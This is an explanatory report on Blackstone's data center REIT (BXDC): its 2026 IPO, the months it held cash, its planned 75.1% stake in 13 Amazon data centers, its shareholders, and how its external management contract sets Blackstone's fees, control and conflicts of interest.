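# Blackstone's data center REIT (BXDC) and its purchase of a 75% stake in 13 AWS data centers

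## What is BXDC, and what does a data center landlord own?

On 11 November 2026, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. (BXDC, after its ticker on the New York Stock Exchange) agreed with affiliates of Amazon to take 75.1% of two joint ventures that will own 13 new data centers in Indiana and Mississippi. The whole portfolio is worth $5.0 billion. BXDC expects to put in $1.9 billion of its own cash. Amazon will keep the remaining 24.9% and rent the buildings back.

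These terms come from Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Form 8-K* (2026), a notice that listed American companies must file with the federal markets regulator after a major event. BXDC announced the signed agreement on 16 November, before the purchase had closed. *BXDC buys 75% of 13 AWS data centres* (Dina, 2026) gave the fourth quarter of 2026 as the expected closing time. Press reports tend to speak of a "$5bn deal", but that figure is the value of all 13 buildings, including the part that Amazon keeps and the part that lenders will finance, not the price of BXDC's stake.

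Blackstone, which manages BXDC under contract, is a New York investment firm with more than $1.3 trillion under management in property, private companies, infrastructure and loans. BXDC's shares began trading on 14 May 2026 after a public sale at $20 a share, according to Simpson Thacher's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Completes Initial Public Offering* (2026). The Amazon purchase is BXDC's first. The other party to the agreement is Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, which rents out computing power over the internet. AWS is a hyperscaler, the industry's word for the few companies, including Microsoft, Google and Meta, that run cloud computing at the largest scale.

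### Real estate investment trusts

BXDC is a real estate investment trust (REIT), a company that owns property and avoids most corporate income tax by paying out most of its taxable income. Congress created REITs in 1960 so that small investors could own shares in large properties such as office buildings.

An ordinary American corporation pays 21% federal tax on its profit, and its shareholders then pay tax on their dividends. A REIT can deduct the dividends it pays from its taxable income, so it pays no corporate tax on the profit it distributes. From $100 of profit, an ordinary corporation can distribute $79, while a REIT can distribute the full $100. In return, a REIT must distribute at least 90% of its taxable income each year, excluding capital gains. It must also keep at least three quarters of its assets in real estate, cash and government securities, so a company that put most of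 its money into computer chips or technology shares would not qualify.

Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust wrote in its share sale prospectus that it intended to elect REIT status starting with the tax year in which it received the investors' money. As long as it followed the REIT rules, it would then generally owe no federal income tax on the taxable income it distributed to shareholders.

The payout rule makes it hard for a REIT to fund growth from its earnings. It can usually keep some cash because depreciation (a yearly deduction for wear on its buildings) lowers taxable income without using cash, but this is seldom enough for a large purchase. To expand substantially, a REIT must sell new shares or borrow, so its shareholders have reason to watch its share price and borrowing costs.

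BXDC is a listed REIT, so investors who want to leave sell their shares to other investors on the exchange at the market price. These sales take no cash out of BXDC. The share price can be well above or below the value of the property behind each share, and it can drop sharply even when nothing has happened to the buildings or the tenants.

Blackstone also manages an unlisted REIT, Blackstone Real Estate Income Trust (BREIT). Its shares don't trade on an exchange, so BREIT sets a price each month from estimates of what its properties are worth. It sells new shares at about that price and buys shares back from investors who want to leave, up to a limit. The price is steadier than a listed REIT's, but investors can't always sell when they want to. In late 2022 they asked to sell more than the limit allowed, and for over a year BREIT met only part of their requests.

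BREIT's investors already own a lot of data center property. QTS, a data center company, made up 22.5% of BREIT's real estate asset value at the end of March 2026, according to CRE Daily's *Blackstone Launches BXDC With $1.75B Data Center IPO*. The rest of BREIT is other commercial property, while BXDC's only business is data centers.

### The layers of a data center

A data center is a building that houses computers and keeps them powered and cool. It contains several kinds of property, which can have different owners. The table shows who usually owns what in a powered shell, a data center building with a power connection that the tenant fits out with everything else.

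| Layer | What it includes | Who owns it in a powered shell |
|---|---|---|
| Land | The site, often a campus with several buildings | Landlord |
| Power connection | The link that brings grid electricity to the building | Landlord, though the local utility may own the lines and part of the substation |
| Building | Foundations, walls, roof, floors strong enough for heavy equipment | Landlord |
| Cooling and electrical equipment | Chillers, pumps, switchgear, batteries, backup generators | Tenant |
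| Computers | Servers, chips, storage, network equipment | Tenant |

The split between what the landlord owns and what the tenant owns varies by lease. Some landlords also install the cooling and backup power, an arrangement called a turnkey data center, and charge more rent. Dina reported that the 13 Amazon buildings are powered shells, so the joint ventures will own the campuses and Amazon will own what it puts inside.

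The industry measures data centers by the electricity available to their computers, in megawatts, more often than by floor area. CoStar News' *Blackstone launches data center REIT in bet on AI boom* (2026) equates one megawatt with the demand of about 700 homes. The 13 buildings have a total of 647 megawatts, roughly what 450,000 homes use, and are valued at about $7.7 million a megawatt. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Company Presentation* (2026), which described BXDC's plans to investors in August, assumed an average of $15 million a megawatt. Two likely reasons for the gap are the absence of cooling and electrical equipment and the buildings' location, since BXDC had mostly been looking at established markets such as Northern Virginia and Phoenix, where land and power are scarcer.

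Hyperscalers that lease a powered shell often spend two to three times the project's original construction cost on their own equipment and network, CoStar News reported from BXDC's April filing with the regulator. A shell that cost $100 million to build might therefore hold $200 million to $300 million of the tenant's property. BXDC argues that tenants stay because this makes moving out expensive and risky, and it put the historical renewal rate on hyperscale leases above 90%.

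The mechanism is plausible, but the number may be unreliable because it comes from a company that was about to sell shares and is based on a short record. BXDC's presentation shows that annual data center leasing in the United States grew 37-fold in about a decade, so most of the space that hyperscalers now rent on 10- to 20-year leases has not reached its first renewal. The early tenants who did renew rented far less space.

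BXDC, then, is not buying chips, and it is not buying AI companies. It is buying buildings and a right to rent. If the machines inside earn Amazon a fortune, BXDC receives the rent in the lease and the small fixed increase that the lease adds each year. If they lose money, Amazon owes the same rent until the lease runs out, and Amazon also bears the cost when its chips go out of date. The fortunes of AI reach BXDC's shareholders more slowly, through the tenant's decision to renew and through the price that another buyer would pay for the building. (Blackstone does have a venture with Google built around Google's AI chips, but that is a separate business.)

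### Rent, value and debt

Suppose that a landlord owns a building worth $100 million and lets it to one tenant for $7 million a year.

Under a triple-net lease, the tenant pays the property taxes, insurance and upkeep on top of the rent. The landlord has almost no property costs, so nearly all of the $7 million in rent is net operating income, which is rent minus the owner's property costs, before interest, fees and income tax. A landlord with a different lease could earn the same amount by charging $9 million and paying $2 million of those costs itself. But if taxes and repairs then rose by $500,000, its income would fall to $6.5 million until it could raise the rent, while the landlord with the triple-net lease would still have $7 million.

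Amazon's leases are triple-net, the kind Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust mainly looks for. The trust may also accept leases in which the tenant reimburses most of the operating expenses and the landlord pays the rest.

The capitalization rate, or cap rate, is first-year net operating income divided by the property's value:

cap rate = $7 million ÷ $100 million = 7%

Buyers use the cap rate to compare prices. A higher cap rate means a lower price for the same income. A buyer who insists on 8% will pay $87.5 million for this building, while one who accepts 6% will pay almost $117 million. The value can move by that much with the same rent and tenant if buyers become more nervous or can earn more elsewhere.

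The Amazon portfolio's $5.0 billion value reflects an initial cap rate of 7.0%, which implies first-year net operating income of about $350 million for the whole portfolio. BXDC's shareholders will receive much less than that, because Amazon owns a quarter of the joint ventures and interest and fees must also be paid.

The last of these measures is the loan-to-value ratio, which is debt divided by the value of the property that secures it. If the owner of the $100 million building has a $40 million mortgage, the ratio is 40%. BXDC's stated long-term target is about 40%, though its manager may go higher when it thinks a purchase justifies doing so.

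Borrowing raises the owner's return only if the loan's interest rate is lower than the building's yield. At an interest rate of, say, 5%, the mortgage costs $2 million a year and leaves $5 million of the building's income. The owner put in $60 million, so it earns 8.3% on its own money, compared with the 7% that the building yields without debt. At 8% interest, the owner would keep $3.8 million, a return of 6.3%.

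Debt also concentrates losses on the owner. If buyers start to demand a cap rate of 8%, the building's value falls by $12.5 million, or 12.5%. The owner still owes the lender $40 million, so the owner's share drops from $60 million to $47.5 million, a loss of about 21%. The loan-to-value ratio rises to about 46% without any new borrowing. A lender may then offer less, or charge more, when the mortgage comes up for renewal.

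### What BXDC set out to buy

Property investors call a building stabilized once it is finished, leased and earning rent. BXDC set out to buy new, stabilized data centers in the United States that were fully leased long-term to hyperscalers with strong credit ratings. CRE Daily's *Data Center REIT IPO Launches With Blackstone* reported that BXDC did not plan to buy land or build data centers itself at first, though its prospectus allowed it to occasionally buy a building still in development.

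A buyer on these terms avoids the risks that construction runs late or over budget and that no tenant signs a lease. In exchange, it pays a higher price, which rewards the developer for taking those risks.

The obvious seller of a data center is a developer that built it to rent to a hyperscaler. BXDC's stake in Amazon's 13 buildings instead comes from a sale-leaseback, in which the seller immediately rents the property back and keeps using it. If Amazon had built the $100 million building for itself, it could sell it, take the cash and start paying $7 million a year in rent, while leaving its servers in place. In the actual transaction, Amazon sells only part of its interest, so it becomes the tenant of joint ventures in which it keeps a minority stake.

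Sale-leasebacks could considerably widen the choice of buildings. In August, BXDC estimated its market at about $275 billion in 2025 and more than $1 trillion by 2030. That estimate covered only data centers owned by third parties, not those that hyperscalers had built and kept. BXDC now argues that buying from hyperscalers "doubles our total addressable market" (quoted by Dina). How much of that property comes up for sale depends on whether other hyperscalers see the same advantage in selling that Amazon does.

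## Who put $2 billion into a trust that owned nothing?

Blackstone reportedly began approaching sovereign wealth funds, which invest on behalf of governments, and other institutional investors before BXDC's share sale had a price or a date. *Blackstone lays groundwork for new $2B data center REIT* (Walter-Warner, 2026) described these approaches, relying on earlier press reports and naming no fund. It also cited a Bloomberg report that the sale could raise $2 billion, which turned out to be right.

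### The share sale

On 10 April, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (2026) announced that it had publicly filed a registration statement, which a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the public. It had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price. Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust files* (2026) put the offering at up to $100 million, a twentieth of what BXDC went on to raise. Companies often put a placeholder amount in a first filing and replace it later, so the gap doesn't mean that demand surprised Blackstone.

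On 13 May, Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (2026) set the terms of its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. It would sell 87.5 million shares at $20 each, for a total of $1.75 billion. Twenty-nine banks and brokers handled the sale, including Blackstone's own capital markets business. BXDC had no existing business whose future earnings investors could estimate, as they do in most IPOs, so a $20 share was a claim on $20 of cash, less the costs of the sale.

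BXDC began trading on 14 May and was at $19.68 around midday, according to Bisnow's *Blackstone's Data Center REIT Hits Its $1.75B Initial Target In Debut* (2026). MarketBeat's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) 10K Form and Latest SEC Filings 2026* (2026) lists $20.12 for the following day, up 31 cents, which implies a first-day close of $19.81. New shares often jump on their first day because banks price them below what investors would pay. BXDC's shares hardly moved, as one might expect when the company's only asset is cash.

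BXDC had also given the banks 30 days to buy more shares at $20. Banks that run an IPO usually sell about 15% more shares than the headline number. If the market price falls below the IPO price, they buy the extra shares in the market, and that buying supports the price. If it stays above, they buy them from the company under the option. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust announced that the banks used the option in full, buying 13,119,900 shares for another $262 million. That brought the total to a little over $2.0 billion from 100.6 million shares. Even without the extra shares, the $1.75 billion sale was the third-largest IPO by any REIT and the largest by a blind pool REIT, according to Simpson Thacher, the law firm that advised BXDC.

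IPO investors were also due bonus shares equal to 1% of their investment. Someone who paid $20,000 for 1,000 shares would end up with 1,010, making the effective price $19.80 a share, according to Renaissance Capital's *Newly-formed data center REIT Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust prices $1.75 billion IPO* (2026).

A bonus like this makes investors richer only if someone else pays for it. If the trust issues the extra shares to every buyer in proportion, each buyer owns 1% more shares but the same portion of the trust's cash. BXDC doesn't seem to have done that by early October, when Equibles' *BXDC · Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc* (2026) put the share count at 100.65 million. That matches the shares sold in the IPO plus 30,000 that the trust awarded to four directors, which appear in Equibles' *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc*. So either an existing holder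 supplied the bonus shares or investors had not yet received them.

### Why a blind pool takes unusual trust

Quartr's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) Registration filing summary* (2026) described BXDC as a blind pool, a fund that raises money before it has chosen what to buy. BXDC could show investors only a plan, whereas a REIT that already owns buildings when it lists can show its leases, rents, debts and past results.

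Blind pools are common among private property funds, but their investors usually promise money and hand it over as the manager finds properties to buy. BXDC took the full $2 billion at the start. A special-purpose acquisition company, or SPAC, also takes the money first, but its shareholders can ask for it back once they see which company it plans to merge with. A BXDC shareholder who dislikes a purchase can only sell to another investor at the market price.

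The manager may also overpay. Shareholders grow impatient because cash earns less than buildings are supposed to, and sellers know how much cash the trust has and that it has publicly said it will spend it.

Blackstone could have avoided some of this by starting BXDC with buildings that its other funds already owned, but Walter-Warner reported that BXDC would not buy from those funds. That protects shareholders from a sale in which Blackstone is on both sides, but it also meant that the trust had to either start with no buildings or wait until it had lined up purchases from other sellers. On the *Q2 2026 Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc Earnings Call* (2026), Anthony Marone, BXDC's chief financial officer, said it didn't wait because Blackstone wanted to move fast and make BXDC the first listed REIT to specialize in stabilized data centers. Blackstone also wanted developers who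 needed cash to see BXDC as an obvious buyer.

The trust had no buildings to show investors, so it presented Blackstone's record instead. Its registration statement, reproduced in Intrinio's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc*, put Blackstone's data center and digital infrastructure transactions since 2018 at about $225 billion, including more than $150 billion of data center assets. The statement also said that chief executive Nick Pell had been president of Link Logistics, a large warehouse owner, and that chief investment officer Mike Forman had worked on all of Blackstone's data center investments.

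This is good evidence that Blackstone knows the market and its sellers, but weaker evidence that BXDC's shareholders will do well. The $225 billion measures the size of the deals, not the profit investors made on them. Blackstone's best-known data center company, QTS, also develops data centers, so its returns are a poor guide to what BXDC can earn from finished buildings.

Bisnow reported that Blackstone also had a list of possible purchases worth about $25 billion, in markets such as Northern Virginia, Ohio, Phoenix, Maryland and Austin. BXDC aimed to invest the IPO money within six to twelve months, and Blackstone waived its fees for the first six. BXDC signed with Amazon on 11 November, just inside six months. Investors in May had little reason to expect that BXDC would buy in Indiana and Mississippi, which were not among the markets Bisnow named, or that it would plan to put nearly all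 of its cash into one purchase.

Finally, Blackstone put in its own money. It had indicated that it would buy $200 million of shares, or 11% of the planned $1.75 billion. *BXDC Insider Trading* (2026) lists filings showing that a Blackstone treasury company bought about 9.5 million shares for $189.7 million, at the same $20 a share as everyone else. Pell and Katharine Keenan, who chairs the board, each spent $500,000, according to Arkolith's *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc*. Five other executives and directors bought smaller amounts, and the seven together spent $1.5 million. Blackstone's stake is large enough that it would lose a significant amount on a bad purchase, but it also earns fees from the trust, which other shareholders don't.

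### The shareholders on record

In August, Marone said Blackstone and its employees owned 11% of the shares, or about 11 million. The treasury company, executives and directors account for 9.6 million. Other employees or Blackstone companies presumably hold the remaining 1.5 million or so.

Most public information about BXDC's other shareholders comes from Form 13F. Investment managers that control at least $100 million of American listed shares must use this form to report their holdings to the SEC within 45 days of each quarter's end. In early October, Equibles counted about 110 managers that had reported holding BXDC shares. The largest holder among them was Cohen & Steers, a New York manager that specializes in property shares. Nearly all of these reports were for holdings at the end of June.

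Equibles put the institutions' combined holding at 93.7%. Adding the 11% that Blackstone and its employees own gives almost 105%, so the two groups must overlap or some shares must be counted twice. Blackstone's treasury company may be among the institutions, and short selling may have caused double counting. A short seller borrows shares and sells them, hoping to buy them back for less. The fund that lent the shares and the fund that bought them may then both report them. The 93.7% figure supports the view that institutions own most of BXDC, but subtracting it from 100% doesn't give a reliable figure for private individuals' holdings.

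The table shows the larger holdings in *BXDC Insider Trading*, which gives each manager's latest report up to mid-November.

| Holder | Shares (millions) | Share of BXDC | Date of holding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blackstone treasury company | 9.5 | 9.4% | 15 May |
| Wellington Management | 3.9 | 3.8% | 30 June |
| State Street | 2.2 | 2.2% | 30 September |
| AEW Capital Management | 2.1 | 2.1% | 30 September |
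| Alberta Investment Management | 1.5 | 1.5% | 30 September |
| Russell Investments | 1.1 | 1.1% | 30 September |
| Aberdeen | 0.7 | 0.7% | 30 September |
| Marshall Wace | 0.6 | 0.6% | 30 September |

The 23 managers on that list with September figures together held about 10 million shares, a tenth of the total. Cohen & Steers is not one of them, so the September figures are far from complete. An investor that passes 5% must also file a separate disclosure, usually Schedule 13G if it isn't seeking control. Only Blackstone is above 5% in the table.

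State Street's holding in BXDC grew fivefold over the third quarter. The increase may not reflect a judgment about the company, because State Street runs many index funds, which have to buy a stock once it joins the index they follow.

Insider Monkey's *Baron Capital Adds Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC) on Strong Leadership* reported, from the fund's second-quarter letter to investors, that the Baron Small Cap Fund chose BXDC for its management and its list of possible purchases. Both were still unproven at that point. People who invest in the fund own part of BXDC indirectly, even if they didn't choose it themselves. Individuals can also buy the shares directly through a broker, but they don't have to report small holdings, so they can't be counted from the filings.

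No filing in these lists confirms that a sovereign wealth fund owns shares. The closest candidate is Alberta Investment Management, which invests public money for the Canadian province of Alberta. Its clients have included the province's Heritage Fund, a savings fund built on oil revenue that is sometimes counted as a sovereign wealth fund. But a 13F report gives a manager's total without identifying the clients, so the shares may just as well belong to a pension fund. For the same reason, a Gulf or Asian state fund could own BXDC through an outside manager without being named.

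The reports also show only what a manager held on the last day of a quarter, not what it bought in the IPO. A fund could have bought in May and sold in June without appearing in them. They also leave out short positions, so a hedge fund such as Marshall Wace might report half a million shares while betting against the same company.

### Six months in cash

From May to November, BXDC mostly held cash and earned interest on it. Marone told investors that it ended June with $2 billion in total assets, almost all in cash and similar holdings, and no debt. It also had an unused $1 billion credit line. The money earned $9.3 million in interest in the six and a half weeks to the end of June, an annual rate of a little under 4%. After $0.8 million in credit line fees and $1.4 million in administrative costs, net income was $7.1 million.

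REITs also report funds from operations (FFO), which is net income with depreciation and amortization added back, according to the Associated Press' *Blackstone Digital Q2 Earnings Snapshot* (2026). The standard definition also excludes gains and losses on property sales. REITs add back depreciation because accountants write down a building every year, even if its market value is rising. If a building brings in $7 million after other costs and the yearly write-down is $2.5 million, net income is $4.5 million, but FFO is $7 million. The write-down uses no cash, so FFO gives a better idea of what a REIT can pay out.

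BXDC had nothing to write down, so its FFO for the second quarter was the same $7.1 million as its net income. Yet it reported net income of $0.14 a share and FFO of only $0.07. The difference comes entirely from the number of shares. Accounting rules required BXDC to average its share count over the whole quarter, including the weeks before the IPO when it had practically no shares, and that gave 50 million. For FFO it averaged only the period after the IPO, which gave 99 million. The $0.07 is closer to what a shareholder's money earned. (The Associated Press gave FFO as 8 cents, but that was adjusted FFO, which also leaves out $535,000 of costs for setting up the company.)

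BXDC held the money for the whole third quarter. Net income rose to $15.6 million, or $0.15 a share, and FFO was also $0.15 a share, according to secwatch.observer's *BXDC Q3 net income $15.6M; agrees $5.0B Amazon sale-leaseback* (2026). Analysts had expected earnings of $0.13. Still, $0.15 a quarter is only about 3% a year on a $20 share, even with Blackstone's fees waived. Shareholders could have earned more by owning the same kind of cash holdings themselves, but they had bought BXDC for the buildings and accepted the low income while they waited.

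BXDC had said it planned to pay quarterly dividends, but Stock Analysis' *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. (BXDC)* (2026) listed none in June, and *BXDC Insider Trading* still showed no dividend yield on 16 November. If taxable income is close to reported income, the 90% payout rule would require BXDC to distribute at least 20 cents a share for the second and third quarters combined.

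The share price did well at first. It closed above $22 on 11 June, was $21.77 the next day, and reached $22.90 at its peak. By 4 August, the day of the second-quarter results, it had slipped to $20.20 (FinancialContent, *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust Inc. Common Stock (NYSE:BXDC) Stock Quote*, 2026). On 2 October it closed at $17.27, down 16% in 20 trading days, while a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index of large American companies lost 0.5%. By then short sellers had borrowed about 4.1 million shares, up from half a million in June.

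Just before the Amazon announcement on 16 November, the share price was $16.68, and it had been as low as $15.35 (Rich, 2026, *Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (NYSE:BXDC) Issues Earnings Results*). An investor who had paid $20 in May was down about 17%. Analysts were more hopeful, with an average price target of $23.46, but some work for banks that had sold the shares. Citigroup, a lead bank in the IPO, advised clients to buy in October while cutting its target from $23 to $20.

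BXDC had no tenants it could lose or buildings that could fall in value, and it still had its cash. The latest balance sheet that Equibles used showed about $1.94 billion in cash, or $19.28 a share. At a share price of $16.68, the trust's market value was $1.68 billion, about 13% less than its cash.

Shareholders can't withdraw the trust's cash, so its shares can trade for less than the cash behind them. Their price depends on what investors think Blackstone will turn the money into, after fees. By November, investors were paying about 87 cents for each dollar in the trust. Rising interest rates, a gloomier view of data centers or doubt about the manager could each produce such a discount, and the price alone doesn't show which mattered most. The discount also made it costly for BXDC to grow, because any new share it sold at $16.68 would have given the buyer a claim on more than $19 of cash,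 at the expense of existing shareholders.

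## How does Blackstone control the trust, and how is it paid?

BXDC has a chief executive, a finance chief and a board of directors, but the people who run it day to day work for Blackstone. Under this arrangement, called external management, a REIT pays a separate company a fee to find its buildings, arrange its loans and keep its accounts. Most large American REITs employ their own managers instead. BXDC's Manager is BX REIT Advisors L.L.C., a Blackstone affiliate. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Management Agreement* (2026), which took effect when the IPO closed, sets the Manager's powers and pay.

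The Manager supplies BXDC's officers, who must give the trust as much time as its level of activity requires. Marone, the chief financial officer, also heads real estate finance for all of Blackstone, and Forman, the chief investment officer, also leads Blackstone's property acquisitions in the Americas and its digital infrastructure investing worldwide, according to Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust's *Executive and Other Senior Officers*.

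### Who approves a purchase

The contract gives the Manager "plenary authority" over BXDC's business, under the board's supervision. The board exercises control mainly through investment guidelines, which the independent directors review at least once a year. Changing or waiving the guidelines requires a majority of the whole board and a majority of the independent directors. Within the guidelines, the Manager can buy, sell and borrow without asking the board about each transaction. Under the contract, the board is not "required or expected" to approve individual investments.

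A 14-person investment committee approves purchases for Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust (BXDC), which named the members in its registration statement. They include Stephen Schwarzman, Blackstone's co-founder and chief executive, and Jonathan Gray, its president, but none of BXDC's independent directors. The Amazon data center purchase therefore needed no board vote as long as it fitted the trust's guidelines, though the directors may have held one anyway.

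The board has seven members. Keenan, Pell and Michael Diverio, who works in Blackstone's infrastructure group, come from the Blackstone side. The four independent directors know the industry well:

- Thomas Bartlett ran American Tower, which owns mobile phone masts, and sat on the board of the data center company Equinix.
- Christopher Capossela was Microsoft's chief marketing officer.
- Diane Morefield was finance chief of CyrusOne, a data center REIT.
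- Mark Myers headed commercial property lending at Wells Fargo.

Independent directors must meet the stock exchange's independence rules and BXDC's own. A director can meet both and still have a past connection to Blackstone. Morefield, for example, used to sit on the board of Link Logistics, the Blackstone warehouse company where Pell was president.

As long as the contract lasts, the Manager can name up to three directors. If shareholders vote one of them down, BXDC must use its best efforts to get that person, or another Blackstone choice, onto the board. The board also needs the Manager's written consent to change its size or remove a Blackstone director. The independent directors have a majority of four to three, but they can't enlarge it by adding seats without that consent.

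### The fee formulas

Blackstone earns a management fee every quarter and, in good times, an incentive fee on top. Both depend on market capitalization, the value of all the shares at the market price. The contract defines it as the average share price during the quarter multiplied by the average number of shares:

annual management fee = 1% × average share price × average number of shares

The 1% rate applies to the first $25 billion of market value. It drops to 0.9% on the next $25 billion, 0.8% on the $25 billion after that and 0.7% on anything above $75 billion. New Project Media's *Blackstone has USD 25bn of near-term opportunities in sights* gave the same rates from the prospectus. BXDC would have to grow to more than 12 times its IPO size to reach the first reduction, though it presents the tiers as a saving that comes with scale. Even at $30 billion, the fee would be $295 million,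 or 0.98% of market value.

The incentive fee is another 0.25% a year of market value. Blackstone earns it for any quarter that meets two conditions:

- Total shareholder return, meaning the change in the share price plus dividends, divided by the starting price, is at least 8% over the past 12 months. In BXDC's first year, the measurement starts from the $20 IPO price and the result is annualized.
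- The average share price over the 90 days before the end of the quarter is above $20.

The return calculation also uses 90-day average prices, so a brief jump in the share price on the last day of a quarter won't earn Blackstone the fee. Blackstone receives both fees in cash. Paying it in shares would leave the trust with more cash and increase Blackstone's exposure to the share price, but the new shares would dilute other shareholders.

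BXDC's August presentation calls the $20 condition a "high-water mark". In most funds, a high-water mark moves up with each new peak, so the manager can't charge twice for the same gain. BXDC's stays at $20, apart from adjustments for events such as stock splits. If the shares rose to $30, fell to $22 and recovered to $24 a year later, Blackstone could earn the incentive fee on that 9% return, even though anyone who had bought at $30 would still be down 20%.

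Suppose BXDC has 100 million shares at $20 each, for a market value of $2 billion. Suppose also that it is past its first anniversary and, for simplicity, pays no dividend.

| Share price over the year | Management fee | Incentive fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $20 | $20.0 million | None | $20.0 million |
| Climbs steadily from $20 to $23 | $21.5 million | $2.8 million | $24.3 million |
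| Jumps 15% to $23 at the start and stays there | $23.0 million | $5.8 million | $28.8 million |

In the steady-climb scenario, only the last two quarters pass the 8% test. If the price stays at $20, no dividend could trigger the incentive fee, because the average price has to be above $20.

A 15% rise in the share price adds $300 million to the value of shareholders' stock and raises Blackstone's pay by at most $8.8 million, about 3% of the gain. That is a small share by the standards of investment funds, whose managers often take 10% to 20% of profits. Most of Blackstone's income from BXDC therefore comes from the 1% management fee, which it earns whether or not shareholders make money. If the shares stayed at $23 for a second year, Blackstone would earn no incentive fee but would still collect a $23 million management fee.

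BXDC is currently well short of triggering the incentive fee. On 23 October its shares were at $16.00 and its market value was about $1.6 billion, according to Equibles' *Debt Profile*. At that market value, Blackstone would earn about $16 million a year. The shares would have to rise 25% to return to $20.

Blackstone charged neither fee for the first six months after the IPO. At a market value of $2 billion, this saved shareholders about $10 million, or 10 cents a share. Simpson Thacher announced the completion of the IPO on 15 May, so the six months ended around 15 November, a few days after BXDC signed with Amazon. The fees depend on the value of BXDC's shares, so they would have started then even if it had still owned no buildings. At the mid-November share price, the first bill, covering the period to the end of December, would be about $2 million.

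### What the trust pays besides the fees

The Manager pays the salaries and bonuses of its own staff, including BXDC's executives. BXDC pays nearly all other expenses, including lawyers, auditors, interest, insurance, the independent directors' pay and its share of technology and travel costs. It also pays the cost of investigating purchases that are not completed.

For the first year, Blackstone advances the cost of setting up BXDC and preparing the IPO, excluding the banks' commissions. BXDC repays Blackstone in 20 quarterly instalments from mid-2027 to mid-2032.

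### Ending the contract

The contract runs for a year at a time and renews automatically. BXDC can refuse to renew only if at least two thirds of its independent directors find that the Manager's long-term performance has been "materially detrimental" to the trust. With four independent directors, that takes three votes. The contract gives shareholders no vote on renewal.

BXDC must also give notice at least 180 days before the year ends. The deadline for the first year, which ends in mid-May 2027, was in mid-November 2026, so if the directors decided now to end the agreement, they would have to wait until May 2028.

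BXDC would then owe a termination fee:

termination fee = 3 × (average annual management fee + average annual incentive fee)

The averages cover the 24 months through the quarter before the contract ends. With a market value of $2 billion throughout and no incentive fees, BXDC would owe $60 million, or about 60 cents a share. Leaving in May 2028 would cost less, around $41 million, because the 24 months would include the fee holiday.

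Limits on hiring and on using Blackstone's name may be a larger obstacle to such an exit than money. For two years afterward, neither BXDC nor its new manager could hire anyone who works at Blackstone, or who had left within the previous two years, without the old Manager's consent. BXDC would also lose the right to use Blackstone's name. It would have to replace its executives and rename itself while continuing to collect rent and refinance its loans.

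BXDC can leave on 30 days' notice, without paying the fee, if there is "cause". The contract recognizes these events:

- A court or government body finds, in a final judgment, that the Manager committed a felony or a serious breach of securities law, and this badly harms BXDC's business or the Manager's ability to do its job.
- The Manager goes bankrupt and can't pass the contract to another Blackstone company.
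- The Manager dissolves.
- The Manager commits fraud against BXDC, steals its money, or acts with bad faith, willful misconduct, gross negligence or reckless disregard of its duties.

The last item is not cause to end the contract if an employee was responsible and the Manager takes action against that person and repairs the damage within 30 days. Poor returns and ordinary negligence are not cause either. The Manager also doesn't have to compensate BXDC for a bad investment that results from such negligence.

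Blackstone can leave the contract more easily. It may decline to renew for any reason with 180 days' notice, but it then receives no termination fee. If BXDC seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach, Blackstone can leave and collect the fee.

### Where Blackstone's interests conflict

Blackstone runs other funds that might compete with BXDC for the same buildings. One is BREIT, whose chief executive, Keenan, also chairs BXDC's board. Blackstone normally allocates investments among its funds at its sole discretion, but on a "fair and reasonable basis". For the first 24 months after the IPO, however, BXDC has priority for "yield-oriented, stabilized, long-duration turnkey data center equity investments" that Blackstone finds.

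It is unclear which buildings this promise covers, because the contract doesn't define "turnkey." If the word has its usual industry meaning, BXDC has no priority for powered shells like Amazon's, which come without cooling and backup power. But Blackstone may simply mean buildings that are ready to use. Either way, the priority ends in May 2028.

Blackstone could also be on both sides of a sale. The contract allows BXDC to buy from Blackstone's other funds, though press reports before the IPO said it would not. Before BXDC makes such a purchase or sells to Blackstone, a majority of the independent directors must agree that the terms are at least as good for BXDC as those it could get from an unrelated party. Amazon is not a Blackstone company, so this rule didn't apply to the purchase of the 13 buildings.

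The approval rule covers companies that Blackstone controls, and the Manager judges in good faith which ones those are. New Project Media reported that Blackstone had recently finalized a deal for 49% of Rowan, a data center developer. If BXDC wanted to buy a building from Rowan, the need for a vote could depend on whether the Manager thought Blackstone directed Rowan's affairs.

Blackstone companies can also sell services to BXDC, including property management, accounting, insurance and help with raising money. The terms must again be at least as good as an outsider would offer, but here the contract doesn't require the independent directors to approve them. The Manager only has to keep the directors reasonably informed. Blackstone may also charge fees to companies BXDC invests in, such as for arranging a loan, and it doesn't have to share them with BXDC or deduct them from the management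 fee.

A less obvious conflict could arise over debt. Blackstone has lent more than $10 billion to data center developers and operators, and one of its funds could hold a loan on a building that BXDC owns. If the tenant stopped paying rent, that fund might want to seize the building quickly while BXDC wanted more time. The Manager must try to handle such conflicts fairly under Blackstone's policies, but it generally doesn't have to bring these investments to the board.

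### Does the pay follow the share price?

Critics of external management object that the manager gets paid for making a company bigger, even if the company doesn't become more profitable, and that shareholders can't easily remove the manager. The contract does little to address the complaint about removal, but Blackstone has a better case on pay. Blackstone Digital Infrastructure Trust told investors in August that 100% of the management and incentive fees were "tied to stock performance", and also cited the fee holiday and Blackstone's purchase of shares in the IPO.

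Many external managers earn a percentage of the company's assets or of the money it has raised. Their pay doesn't fall with the share price, and a manager paid on assets can earn more by borrowing to buy more of them. If BXDC paid 1% of its assets, a $400 million building bought entirely with debt would earn Blackstone another $4 million a year. Under the actual contract, Blackstone earns more from the purchase only if the share price rises. The fall in the share price from $20 to $16 has already cut Blackstone's prospective management fee by a fifth.

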